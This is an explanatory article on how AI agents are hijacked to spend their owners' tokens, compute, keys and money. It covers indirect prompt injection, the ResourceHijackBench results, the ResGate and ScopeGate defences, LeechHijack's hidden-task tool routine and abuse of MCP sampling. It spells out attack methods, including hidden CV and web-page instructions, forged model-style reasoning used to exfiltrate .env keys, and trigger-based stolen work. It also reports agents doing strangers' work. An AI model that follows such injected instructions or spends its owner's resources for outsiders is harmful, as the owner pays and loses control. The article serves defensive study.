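# Hijacking AI agents to spend their owners' compute and money

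## What can be stolen from an AI agent's owner?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools (run a command, search the web, send an email) on behalf of its owner. The owner is the person or organisation whose accounts, keys and money the agent uses, and who receives the bill. An agent spends its owner's resources whenever it works, so an outsider who can steer the agent can spend them too. An outsider who copies the agent's keys can spend them without using the agent.

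### How an agent works, and what each step costs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a request. Software on the owner's machine combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model, which usually runs on a provider's computers. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

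The model keeps no memory between calls, so Codex resends the whole history each time. The total data sent over a conversation therefore grows roughly with the square of its length, as Bolin acknowledges.

This matters for the bill because providers charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. OpenAI's rate card for large customers sets separate prices for input tokens, output tokens, and cached input tokens, meaning text at the start of the prompt that the provider already processed in an earlier call. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives typical prices for a top model at the end of 2026: $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

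Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and calls the model 50 times, adding 2,000 tokens before each call after the first. The last prompt holds 108,000 tokens, but the software sends 2.95 million over the whole run. That costs $23.60 at the full input price, or about $1.43 if the cache works throughout (excluding output and any charge for filling the cache). The same work can therefore cost about sixteen times as much when the cache doesn't work, and few owners ever check whether it does.

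The cache only helps while the beginning of the prompt stays identical, and changing the list of tools mid-conversation breaks it. The owner does not always control that list. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which programs called MCP servers provide the tools. An MCP server supplies descriptions of its tools and, later, the results of each call, all of which go into the prompt. It can also change its list of tools while the agent is running. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

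An agent's tools can have their own charges. OpenAI bills $10 per thousand web searches and then bills the retrieved text at the model's token rates, so longer results cost the agent's owner more. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page also lists a per-minute charge for containers, the temporary computers on which a model can run code.

### What the owner hands over

An agent needs access to services to do useful work, usually through API keys, secret strings that let whoever holds them use a service on the owner's account. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what else an agent may hold: graphics processors and storage, cloud budgets and model quotas, official accounts, private documents, and channels such as company email. Some of these run out with use, but no meter records the use of others, such as the authority of an official account.

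Owners often give agents more access than the task needs. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default access every file, credential and service on the machine. Its "heartbeat" feature also prompts the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, so the agent can spend money while its owner is asleep.

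Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner from the provider, which supplies the model, and from non-owners, who are anyone else able to reach the agent. If the agent reads email or is in a group chat, the number of non-owners may be very large.

### Why a model follows a stranger's text

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types it to the model. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it in a web page, file or tool result and waits for an agent to read it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in the indirect form: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the source's content but has no authority over the agent.

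*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database could never execute the data. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation, because it receives one stream of tokens and predicts the next one.

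Developers wrap each part of the prompt in tags for its role (system, user, tool output) and train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags have the intended effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was present. Because the words were the same in every case, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tag. They then tagged a whole conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, as coming from the user. The classifier still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and only 2% of being the user's text, because the style of the writing outweighed the tag. This measure of role confusion also predicted real failures. Across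 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Better training may lower these numbers, but perhaps not to zero. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space, as long as nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof applies to the model itself and does not rule out protecting a budget with ordinary software that blocks a payment whatever the model outputs.

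David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an older term, confused deputy, for a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider. David C expects the confusion to remain and recommends fixed limits on what the system can do. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) is more optimistic in tone and treats these attacks as familiar operating-system problems for which defences already exist. Operating systems have long limited how much memory or processor time a program may take, but many agents run without such limits. The two views are compatible because David C is writing about the model itself, while the paper covers the software around it.

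In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year running. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded cases are still relatively few. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the same list has a separate entry for "unbounded consumption".

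### Four ways to lose

The owner pays in every case below, though they may later get a refund. The cases differ in who benefits and how visible the loss is.

| What happens | Who gains | What the owner pays with | What the owner would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent does an outsider's work | The outsider, who gets the result | Tokens, computer time, quota | Perhaps nothing; the extra use looks like normal work |
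| An outsider inflates the agent's bill | Possibly nobody | Tokens and tool charges | A higher bill, a slow agent or an exhausted quota |
| An outsider takes the key and uses it elsewhere | The thief, and anyone who buys access from the thief | The whole account behind the key | Charges that do not match the agent's own log |
| The agent sends money | The recipient | A bank, card or cryptocurrency balance | A payment nobody ordered |

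Zeng and colleagues use the term "resource hijacking" for cases where an agent works for an outsider who never obtains the resource itself. They put one of their own agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had an outside account ask it to evaluate a model on some samples. The agent ran the evaluation through its configured API and returned the results without disclosing the API key. In a group chat on Lark, a workplace messaging service, another of their agents trained a model for an outsider on the owner's graphics processors. Since the researchers owned both agents, these were demonstrations, not thefts. They show that an owner might miss a real theft, because running evaluations is what such an agent is for.

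A denial-of-wallet attack aims to run up the victim's bill. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a web page with a hidden instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Printing all of them would cost $200 at Fable 5.2's output price, counting one token per word. But a model can only handle a limited number of tokens in one call, so the reply would probably end much earlier. Unit 42 rates this as a low-severity prank.

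Loops could be worse because they have no natural end. Shapira and colleagues had a non-owner tell two agents to respond to each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens, which would cost $2.40 even at Fable 5.2's output price, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped a more expensive loop.

An attacker can use the same kind of hidden text to steal the key. Ye and colleagues gave agents a web page to summarise and access to a machine holding a .env file, where programmers commonly keep keys and passwords. The page contained a command to upload the file to an outside server. A plain fake command worked 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. Adding forged reasoning in the style of the model's own raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. A thief who has the key can use the account from anywhere,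 however the agent behaves afterwards. This is called LLMjacking when the account is for a language model, and it has already happened to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Unit 42 found two websites with hidden instructions for agents to open a PayPal page and send $5,000. Instructions on other pages were meant to make an agent donate through the payment company Stripe or sign its user up for a paid plan. The most common aim in Unit 42's data, at 28.6%, was to make the agent produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 does not report that any agent paid, but in another case an attacker did obtain a transfer through the chatbot Grok and Bankr, an agent that trades cryptocurrency.

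### An old kind of theft

Security teams already use the term "resource hijacking" for most of the thefts that an AI agent's owner could suffer. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that companies use to classify the activity they detect. Its entry T1496, *Resource Hijacking* (2019), covers intruders who mine cryptocurrency on a victim's computers, sell the victim's bandwidth to proxy networks, generate text messages for profit, or send spam through the victim's cloud messaging service. Computing power is valuable enough that criminals compete for it, and MITRE notes that some mining malware shuts down rival miners on the same machine. Bandwidth theft can also damage the victim's reputation if others use the connection for something illegal, according to the description that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces.

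MITRE added LLMjacking to its catalogue in September 2024, when it created a sub-entry for hijacked cloud services. Intruders usually use a reverse proxy, a server that passes other people's requests to the victim's account. They may also switch on a model service the victim has never used, so even an owner who doesn't spend money on AI can be billed for it.

Key theft fits MITRE's T1496 entry very well. A hijacked agent fits less well, because most of the entry assumes that the attacker has broken into something. The closest match is probably SMS pumping, in which attackers repeatedly submit a public web form, such as one that texts a login code, and the company that runs the form pays for the messages. The attackers exploit the form's normal function without breaking in, and the agent on Moltbook was misused in the same way. Getting an agent to send money to an attacker falls outside the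 entry and is closer to ordinary fraud.

MITRE warns in its general entry on resource hijacking that preventive controls cannot easily mitigate the attack, because it abuses normal features of the system. It suggests detection instead, such as looking for sustained high processor use or connections to known mining pools. A hijacked agent that calls the same model as usual would show neither sign. For SMS pumping, however, MITRE does suggest prevention by adding a CAPTCHA test to the form, which makes each request a little harder to automate.

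Earlier thefts of computing resources also offer lessons. Administrators eventually closed most open mail relays, the servers that would forward anybody's email to anybody. Cryptocurrency mining in web browsers largely ended, while mining on hijacked cloud accounts continued. Which controls reduced these thefts (rate limits, meters, hard spending caps, rules about who bears the loss)? Would the same controls work on an agent, when an unauthorised request can look just like an authorised one?

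## Why will an agent do a stranger's work when it refuses to hand over the key?

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about eleven years after it happened. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

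The compiler had permission to write to that file, though the customer did not. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence for the system directory, which it could not keep apart. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and the compiler would have needed changing whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare's engineers then let programs choose which of the two authorities to use for each file, but some programs needed more than two.

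Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there.

An AI agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever someone other than its owner can send it a message, because it can do the sender's task with the authority of its owner's keys. In the Moltbook demonstration by Zeng and colleagues, an outside account had an agent evaluate a model at the owner's expense. Under Hardy's principle, that account would have had to supply its own API key. The agent would still have spent some of its owner's tokens reading the request, so the owner pays something even when the agent refuses.

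### How often agents do the work

Zeng and colleagues built ResourceHijackBench to measure how often this happens. It has 300 scenarios and 900 attack prompts, spread evenly over six kinds of resource. Each case runs in its own copy of a workspace, with local scripts standing in for the real services, so a payment only adds an entry to a log. The agent gets one message and a 300-second time limit.

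Fixed rules then search the logs and the agent's actions for any use or attempted use of the resource. GPT-5.5 judges the cases the rules can't settle. The attack success rate is the share of valid runs that end up classed as unsafe. The procedure as described rechecks cases first judged safe but not those judged unsafe, so the rates may be slightly too high.

The benchmark also compares two ways of going after the same resource. In one, the attacker asks the agent to hand over the resource or the means to control it. In the other, the attacker asks the agent to use it for the attacker's purpose. The goal, the tools and the environment stay the same. These are the success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model:

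| Resource | Examples | Hand it over (OpenClaw) | Use it for me (OpenClaw) | Use it for me (Codex) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | API quotas, credits, subscriptions | 0.7% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Energy | Graphics processors, cloud computing | 6.1% | 93.9% | 79.6% |
| Interaction | Sending messages, posting | 5.4% | 68.9% | 61.5% |
| Knowledge | Private documents, databases | 20.7% | 87.3% | 78.7% |
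| Material | Payments, orders | 5.4% | 76.9% | 57.1% |
| Symbolic | Official accounts, reputation | 6.0% | 85.3% | 64.0% |
| Average | | 7.4% | 84.1% | 72.3% |

The other three models show the same gap on OpenClaw. Gemini-3.5-Flash did the attacker's work in 70.0% of runs, Qwen3.8-Max in 82.8% and GPT-5.5 in 89.6%. Asking for the resource itself worked between 3.4% and 7.6% of the time across all four models. It worked best in the knowledge category, perhaps because using a private document for someone differs little from giving it to them.

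The Codex runs had human approval turned off and gave the model full access to the machine. They show how the model behaves inside Codex's loop, but they are weak evidence of how Codex behaves when it needs approval and its access is limited.

A low attack success rate doesn't prove good judgement either. Gemini-3.5-Flash looked the safest of the four models, but only 4.8% of the failed attacks on it ended in a refusal or another response based on safety or authorisation. In 83.3%, the agent never used the resource. For the other three models, about half of the failures were safety responses. Given the success rates, this means safety responses stopped about 1% of all attacks on Gemini-3.5-Flash and between 5% and 9% on the others.

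### Could the agent have known?

In the undefended runs, OpenClaw passed the attacker's message to the model word for word as a single user turn, with no login or label identifying the sender. By the standard of OpenClaw's documentation, the agents in the benchmark were working as designed. Its *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them, and that people who don't trust each other should not share an agent.

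Zeng and colleagues also gave the agent 900 normal tasks from the resource's owner, each paired with an attack on the same resource. The undefended agent completed 90.4% of the owner's tasks and 84.1% of the attackers'. These similar rates are consistent with the agent being unable to tell strangers from its owner.

This probably explains much of the contrast with keys, although Zeng and colleagues did not test it. A model can refuse to print an API key without knowing who is asking, because even the owner rarely needs to see it in a chat. (Models don't always refuse, and an agent run by METR once revealed its key.) But a request to run an evaluation may be worded identically whether it comes from the owner, as routine work, or from a stranger committing theft.

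Some of the prompts may have contained clues. The instructions for one of the defences warn against claims such as "no need to wait for approval", and an agent could reasonably stop and ask when it reads such a claim from anybody. But that clue would still be in the wording, and an attacker can leave it out.

Zeng and colleagues divide the benchmark's 900 prompts equally into direct, implicit and persistent-context groups. As they describe the set-up, all 900 reach the agent as the user's message, so they are closer to plain requests from a stranger than to instructions hidden in a web page. The benchmark therefore doesn't test indirect prompt injection, and its 84.1% figure is a poor guide to the chance that a hidden instruction will hijack an agent. The figure is more useful for judging what happens when an owner puts an agent in a group chat or on a social network and lets anyone talk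 to it.

### ResGate and the other defences

Zeng and colleagues tested three existing defences and one of their own, ResGate, all on OpenClaw with the same model.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeed | Owner's tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| AgentDoG | A general safety framework for agents | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| Prompt Defense | A written policy on resources in the agent's standing instructions | 57.1% | 64.6% |
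| LlamaFirewall | A check that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| ResGate | A check of the requester's identity against a list | 23.6% | 89.3% |

Prompt Defense and LlamaFirewall stopped about a third of the attacks that would have succeeded, but they also stopped more than a quarter of the owner's work. With LlamaFirewall, the agent completed only 42.0% of the owner's knowledge tasks. The test was also unusual for LlamaFirewall because the attacker's message was in the user's position, so an agent that did what the attacker wanted was still pursuing "the user's" goal.

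ResGate works in stages, before the agent starts on the request:

1. The surrounding software attaches the name of the logged-in user, if there is one. Nothing written in the request can change this name.
2. A small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the request and fills in a form. It records whether the request involves a valuable resource, which of the six categories the resource belongs to, and what the requester wants done with it (read its status, consume it, transfer it, control it, copy it out, modify it, or something else). The model has instructions to ignore any claim of authority in the text.
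3. Ordinary code looks up the category, the action and the user's name in a fixed list that neither model can edit. In the test, anonymous users could only read a resource's status, while the owner could do anything.
4. If the small model keeps failing or returns something the code can't parse, the code refuses the request.

Zeng and colleagues calculated that ResGate reduced the attack success rate to 23.6%, without rerunning the attacks. They applied ResGate to the 750 attacks that had succeeded against the undefended agent and counted every attack it let through as a success. The reported rates imply that it blocked about 540 of the 750. The count could be too low because it ignores attacks that failed the first time but might succeed on a second try, or too high because it assumes that every attack ResGate let through would succeed again.

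The small model in stage 2 is the weak point. None of the attackers was logged in, so the code could only approve an attack if the model described it as a status check or as involving nothing valuable. This happened most often with knowledge resources, where 58.7% of attacks still succeeded. A request to read and summarise a private document looks a lot like ordinary reading.

A much cruder rule, refusing every anonymous request, would have done better on this benchmark. It would have blocked all 900 attacks and let through all 900 normal tasks, because every task from the owner came with the owner's name attached and none of the attacks did. ResGate's model is useful only if some anonymous people should get some service, and the benchmark contains no legitimate anonymous requests. It also contains no requests from people who are logged in but have limited rights, such as a colleague who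 may query a database but may not spend money.

The small drop in normal work completed (1.1 percentage points on average) is less certain than it looks. With ResGate, the agent completed 97.3% of the owner's tasks involving money, up from 85.3% without it, and 78.0% of those involving messages, down from 95.3%. ResGate can only block requests, so it should not make an agent better at payments, and something else probably differed between the runs.

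### Public chatbots as free models

A company's customer-service chatbot has to answer strangers, so a list of authorised people would be useless. The company can only limit which requests the chatbot fulfils. Visitors have asked Amazon's customer-service chatbot for programming code and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. In April 2026, CIO.com reported in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* that it had reproduced off-topic uses like these.

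Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, estimates in the same article that an ordinary support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a programming question more than 2,000. If, hypothetically, 5% of conversations cost ten times as much as the rest, they would make up about a third of the bill. But Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner doubts the problem will do much financial damage, because most large companies pay a flat rate or run their own models.

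The best-known case is disputed. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how developers connected Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, to a programming tool they called ChipotlAI Max. According to Gizmodo, Chipotle then changed the chatbot to prevent this. Chipotle had earlier told CIO.com that a viral post showing Pepper writing code was doctored, and that Pepper could not code and did not use generative AI.

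Firmer evidence comes from Vercel, a web-hosting company that described an attack on its documentation chatbot. On April 12, 2026, traffic rose to about ten times its normal level and peaked at 1,300 requests per minute. At that rate the model would have cost more than $10,000 a day, or a little over half a cent per request. The requests came through residential proxies, which route traffic through the internet connections of ordinary homes, so limiting requests per address had no effect.

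Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of bot requests over two days. Answering them all at half a cent each would have cost between $1,000 and $5,000. That is a real loss, but much less than it would be at $2 per prompt, which Vercel warns an agent can cost. Vercel sells the bot detection that it says brought traffic back to normal within a day.

Resellers have an incentive to look for such chatbots. Willison (2026), a software developer, summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation of a market for discounted tokens, mostly in China, where some sellers send customers' requests through unprotected support bots.

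A filter like ResGate would probably not help much here. Its instructions treat reading or rewriting text that the requester supplies as ordinary work, although the owner pays for every token. The legal position is also unclear. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer Gizmodo interviewed about ChipotlAI Max, did not consider it hacking and compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop.

### Access to a tool and authority for a call

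An agent that can issue refunds or start computing jobs puts more at risk than a chatbot does. ResGate checks the request once, before the agent starts. Another option is to check each tool call when the model issues it.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, separates two decisions that developers tend to treat as one. Capability gating determines which tools the agent has. Per-call authorisation determines whether it may make this particular call, with these values, in this context. A developer who gives an agent a refund tool has only made the first decision, and the agent still needs a rule about how much it may refund and to which account. (Hardy's capabilities are closer to the second decision, despite the name, because each one grants authority over a specific object.)

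Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of two popular frameworks for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company. LangChain looks up the tool the model named, generally checks that the values have the right form, which an attacker's account number does, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex works similarly. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the available actions and the key's permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model chose. Developers can add their own checks, including human approval in the two frameworks. None of the three checks the values against a policy by default, although Stripe's remote server, which Mellafe Zuvic did not examine, may do so.

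Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- The operator's policy includes the tool.
- Every restricted value, such as the destination account, is on the operator's list for that tool.
- For payments, the amount *a* is a finite number with 0 ≤ *a* ≤ the operator's ceiling.
- If the policy requires one, the call comes with an idempotency key, an identifier that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice.

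ScopeGate denies everything else, including any call that causes an error. The policy must never contain anything a model has written, because an attacker who could steer the model could then widen the policy.

The payment condition is worded oddly because of a bug. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling. That comparison is always false for NaN ("not a number"), a special value in computing, so a payment of NaN passed. The corrected version requires the amount to be a number within the range.

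In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account, while ScopeGate denied the same call. ScopeGate also denied all 48 of a fixed set of unauthorised calls. Another model then had 40 attempts to get past it, with ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal as feedback. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but that is a small sample, and Mellafe Zuvic wrote both ScopeGate and the tests.

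The same paper reports how often models attempt unauthorised calls in response to prompt injections, and the framing of the injection mattered a lot. GLM-4.7 attempted the call 28.3% of the time when the injection was a crude request, and every time when it presented the call as necessary for the user's task. Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. With the second framing, the average was 60.3% for twelve low-cost models and 18.9% for fifteen top models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted the call.

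Better models can be much better at resisting injections, because they may notice that an instruction in a document doesn't belong there. GPT-5.5's 89.6% in ResourceHijackBench seems to be a different kind of failure, because a model can't tell who sent an anonymous message, however capable it is.

ScopeGate suits payments because the operator can list the legitimate recipients in advance, but it suits computing less well. The agent on Moltbook used a permitted model to run an ordinary evaluation, and a policy on tools and values would probably have approved this unless it also considered who was asking. ScopeGate also checks each amount separately, so it would not stop a long series of small payments to permitted accounts. *AgentCap* (2026) also proposes authorisation while the agent is running, and draws on Hardy's idea of capabilities.

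### When the owner asks but someone else wrote the instruction

ResGate protects only against attackers who make the request themselves. Suppose the owner logs in and asks the agent to find out why a computing job failed. ResGate approves the request because it comes from the owner and looks reasonable. The agent then opens the job's log, where an attacker has left an instruction to start another job. ResGate doesn't check the log, and it makes no further decisions after approving the owner's request.

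Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, calls this a "hijacked authorized agent" and examines it on supercomputers. Researchers share a supercomputer through a scheduler, a program that queues their jobs and charges the computing time to each project's allocation. Agents have started to do some of this work. Li cites one project in which several agents built and repaired more than 200 scientific software packages, using the error messages to choose each next step. An agent that repairs failed jobs can't ignore the logs, because they contain the evidence it needs.

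In Li's main example, a user belongs to two projects and asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in the first. A poisoned log leads the agent to read the second project's files or launch an unrelated job. The user is allowed to do both, so the operating system and the scheduler record only permitted activity. A login check confirms who the user is, file permissions confirm that the user may open the files, and the scheduler's quota shows how much computing time the account has used, but none of them records what the user asked the agent to do.

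Quotas still limit the damage, since the agent can't use more than the account has left. Li wants tighter limits within the account, so that an agent sent to debug one job cannot use up the whole allocation. Li also proposes labelling every piece of text with its source as it enters the agent's prompt, and restricting the agent to the resources its current task needs.

The last of these is difficult when the work is exploratory, as scientific work often is, because nobody knows in advance what the task will need. Li leaves open how users should define a task's scope in such cases. If the scope is too narrow, the agent will keep stopping to ask for permission, and if it is too broad, the poisoned log can redirect the agent again. Nobody has yet measured how often such attacks would succeed on a supercomputer. Li's paper describes the threat and proposes a benchmark called TaskBound, which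 would test whether agents finish the assigned work, whether hostile text redirects them, and whether a defence leaves them usable.

An attacker can also give an agent extra work through a connected tool, without planting a log on a supercomputer. In an attack called LeechHijack, the tool returns that work along with its normal results, and every request is still made in the owner's name.

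## How can a connected tool use an agent as free computing power?

A tool's results go into the agent's prompt, and the agent's owner pays for whatever the model does with them. A dishonest toolmaker can therefore slip a task into a result and collect the answer from the agent's next input to the tool.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one directory of tools owners can choose from, mcp.so, listed more than 20,000 about a year after its launch. Some tools run on the owner's machine, and others run on the maker's server, where the owner can't inspect the code.

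### How LeechHijack works

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, built a tool that steals work in this way:

1. The attacker publishes a useful tool, such as a calculator, which contains a dormant hidden routine.
2. A trigger activates the routine. It can be a particular word in the tool's input, a random number of ordinary calls, or a certain sequence of tool calls.
3. The tool does the user's job but holds back the result. It contacts the attacker's server, receives a task, and returns that task to the agent in place of the result.
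4. The model works on the task as if it were part of the job, then calls the tool again. The input to this second call includes the model's answer, which the tool forwards to the attacker.
5. The tool returns the original result, and the agent finishes the user's job.

This fits Zeng and colleagues' definition of resource hijacking. The agent only calls a tool that the owner has connected, so checking which tools it may use would not reveal the hijacking. If the tool accepts free text, the hijacking would also be hard to detect by checking the values in each call.

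In the experiments, the agents worked on tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and multi-step problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The stolen work was answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Zhang and colleagues ran one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in three deployments: everything on a local machine, a local agent with remote tools, and everything in the cloud. They then compared four models in the local deployment.

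The paper's headline success rate is 77.25%. Its abstract presents this as an average for an attack tested on four model families, but it is the average for DeepSeek alone across the three deployments. The four models did worse on average when the agents were working on GAIA tasks:

| Model | MMLU answers correct when hijacked | Developer's published MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.9% | 87.1% |
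| Qwen3-30B | 65.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.6% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.6% | 83.4% |

The four rates average 63%. They include only correct answers, so an agent that spent its owner's tokens on a wrong answer counts as a failed attack. All four models are now old, and newer ones might resist better, as some top models did in Mellafe Zuvic's tests.

### Why the owner might not notice

Each added task generally used more than 6,000 tokens, averaging 18.62% of an ordinary request's usage. Much of this was the existing conversation, which the software had to resend to the model, so the owner pays for much more text than the attacker receives. Each hijack caused a delay of about three seconds.

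An extra 6,000 tokens is hard to spot because an agent's token use varies so much from run to run. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation by repeating each user task five times without the attack. One hijack stayed within the normal range for every category of tool, and with browser tools an attacker could hijack the agent up to eight times in a row before exceeding it. Gemini used fewer tokens on average when hijacked (about 72,000 per GAIA task instead of 78,000) because it happened to approach the task differently.

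The user would also have seen little sign of the hijacking in the quality of the results. In the comparison of models, the agents' accuracy on the user's own tasks rose in 14 of 28 combinations of model, benchmark and tool category, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one.

An owner who averaged over hundreds of runs would be more likely to notice a steady increase, but they would need records of unaffected runs for comparison. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could leave the tool harmless until many people depend on it. This delay would get the tool past initial testing, but it would also give careful owners those records.

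### What the defences caught

Zhang and colleagues tried two security scanners for MCP tools. MCP-scan gave one warning, which was about the wording of the calculator's description and unrelated to the hidden routine. MCP-watch reported the same 13 problems in the malicious tool and the clean version. Neither scanner could inspect the code of a tool that runs on the attacker's server.

They had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, read the complete log after each task, and did not report results for any monitor that works while the agent is running. When asked whether the log showed a backdoor attack, DeepSeek flagged 61% of the hijacked runs and about 5% of the clean ones. It caught 96% of the hijacks when Qwen ran on OpenManus, a general-purpose agent, but only 39% on OWL, a system of cooperating agents with more complicated logs.

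When the second model was asked more broadly whether the agent had strayed from its task and wasted resources, it caught nearly every hijack. But it also flagged about 81% of the clean runs, which makes the question useless as an alarm. The owner would also have to pay for the second model to read every log, and that could cost more than the theft.

Zhang and colleagues call for "computational provenance" and "resource attestation" but don't build either. Roughly, computational provenance would record which source led to each piece of work, and resource attestation would give the owner a trustworthy account of what the work used. With a provenance record, the owner could see that 6,000 tokens of work began with a calculator's output, which is suspicious because a calculator's result should need almost no further thought. The record would help less with a research tool, whose results often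 lead to a lot of legitimate reading.

### Sampling, the official way to borrow a model

MCP has a feature called sampling that lets a tool openly use the owner's model. While an MCP server is handling a call from the agent, it can send a prompt to the agent's software (the client). The client runs the prompt on the owner's model and returns the answer to the server.

A guide from the Model Context Protocol project (2025) presented sampling as a way for servers to use AI without "paying for AI models". Microsoft added sampling to its code editor, VS Code, in June 2025. Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025) described it in *The Complete MCP Experience* as perhaps the most upvoted MCP capability. It has legitimate uses, such as letting a server summarise a long file for the user without its own model account.

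Sampling would also be easier to abuse than an ordinary tool result. The model's answer goes straight back to the server, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to call the tool again. By default the request leaves out the agent's conversation, which means the model receives much less text each time.

Unit 42 demonstrated the abuse with a tool that summarises code. The tool's sampling request was for a summary, but a hidden instruction at the end also told the model to write a fictional story. The model wrote both. The story went to the server's log, and the user saw only the summary. The owner paid for about 1,000 extra words, which would cost 4 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's output price, counting one token per word.

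The user missed the story because this programming assistant condensed the tool's output into a short summary before showing it. Unit 42 tested only this assistant, which it does not name, and acknowledges that others may show the full response or warn about hidden content.

The current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), still includes the feature but marks it as deprecated, which means that new software should not adopt it. It will remain for at least twelve months after the July 2026 release. Most of the protections are recommendations:

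| Protection | Status in the specification |
| --- | --- |
| A person can refuse each request | Recommended |
| The client limits how often a server can ask | Recommended |
| Both sides limit the length of tool loops | Recommended |
| The client respects the maximum answer length | Required, but the server sets the maximum |

Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* prohibits a server from asking for sampling unless it is handling a request from the client. A server therefore can't use an idle agent's model, though it could still send many sampling requests during one call if the client doesn't limit them.

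VS Code's Copilot agent asks for approval per server, according to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, so an owner who approves a code summariser may also be approving its later requests. Few other products seem to be exposed. *MCP Clients*, on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, compared the documentation of five popular clients in October 2026 and found sampling only in VS Code's. It also tested one of the others, Claude Code, and confirmed that it does not offer sampling.

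Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* gives low adoption and the difficulty of correct implementation as the main reasons for dropping sampling, and lists better security as an additional benefit. It suggests that servers call model providers directly, so a server's operator would normally use its own key and pay its own bill, much as Hardy's principle would require. Removing sampling would not stop LeechHijack, because it uses only ordinary tool results.

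### Tools that seize the processor

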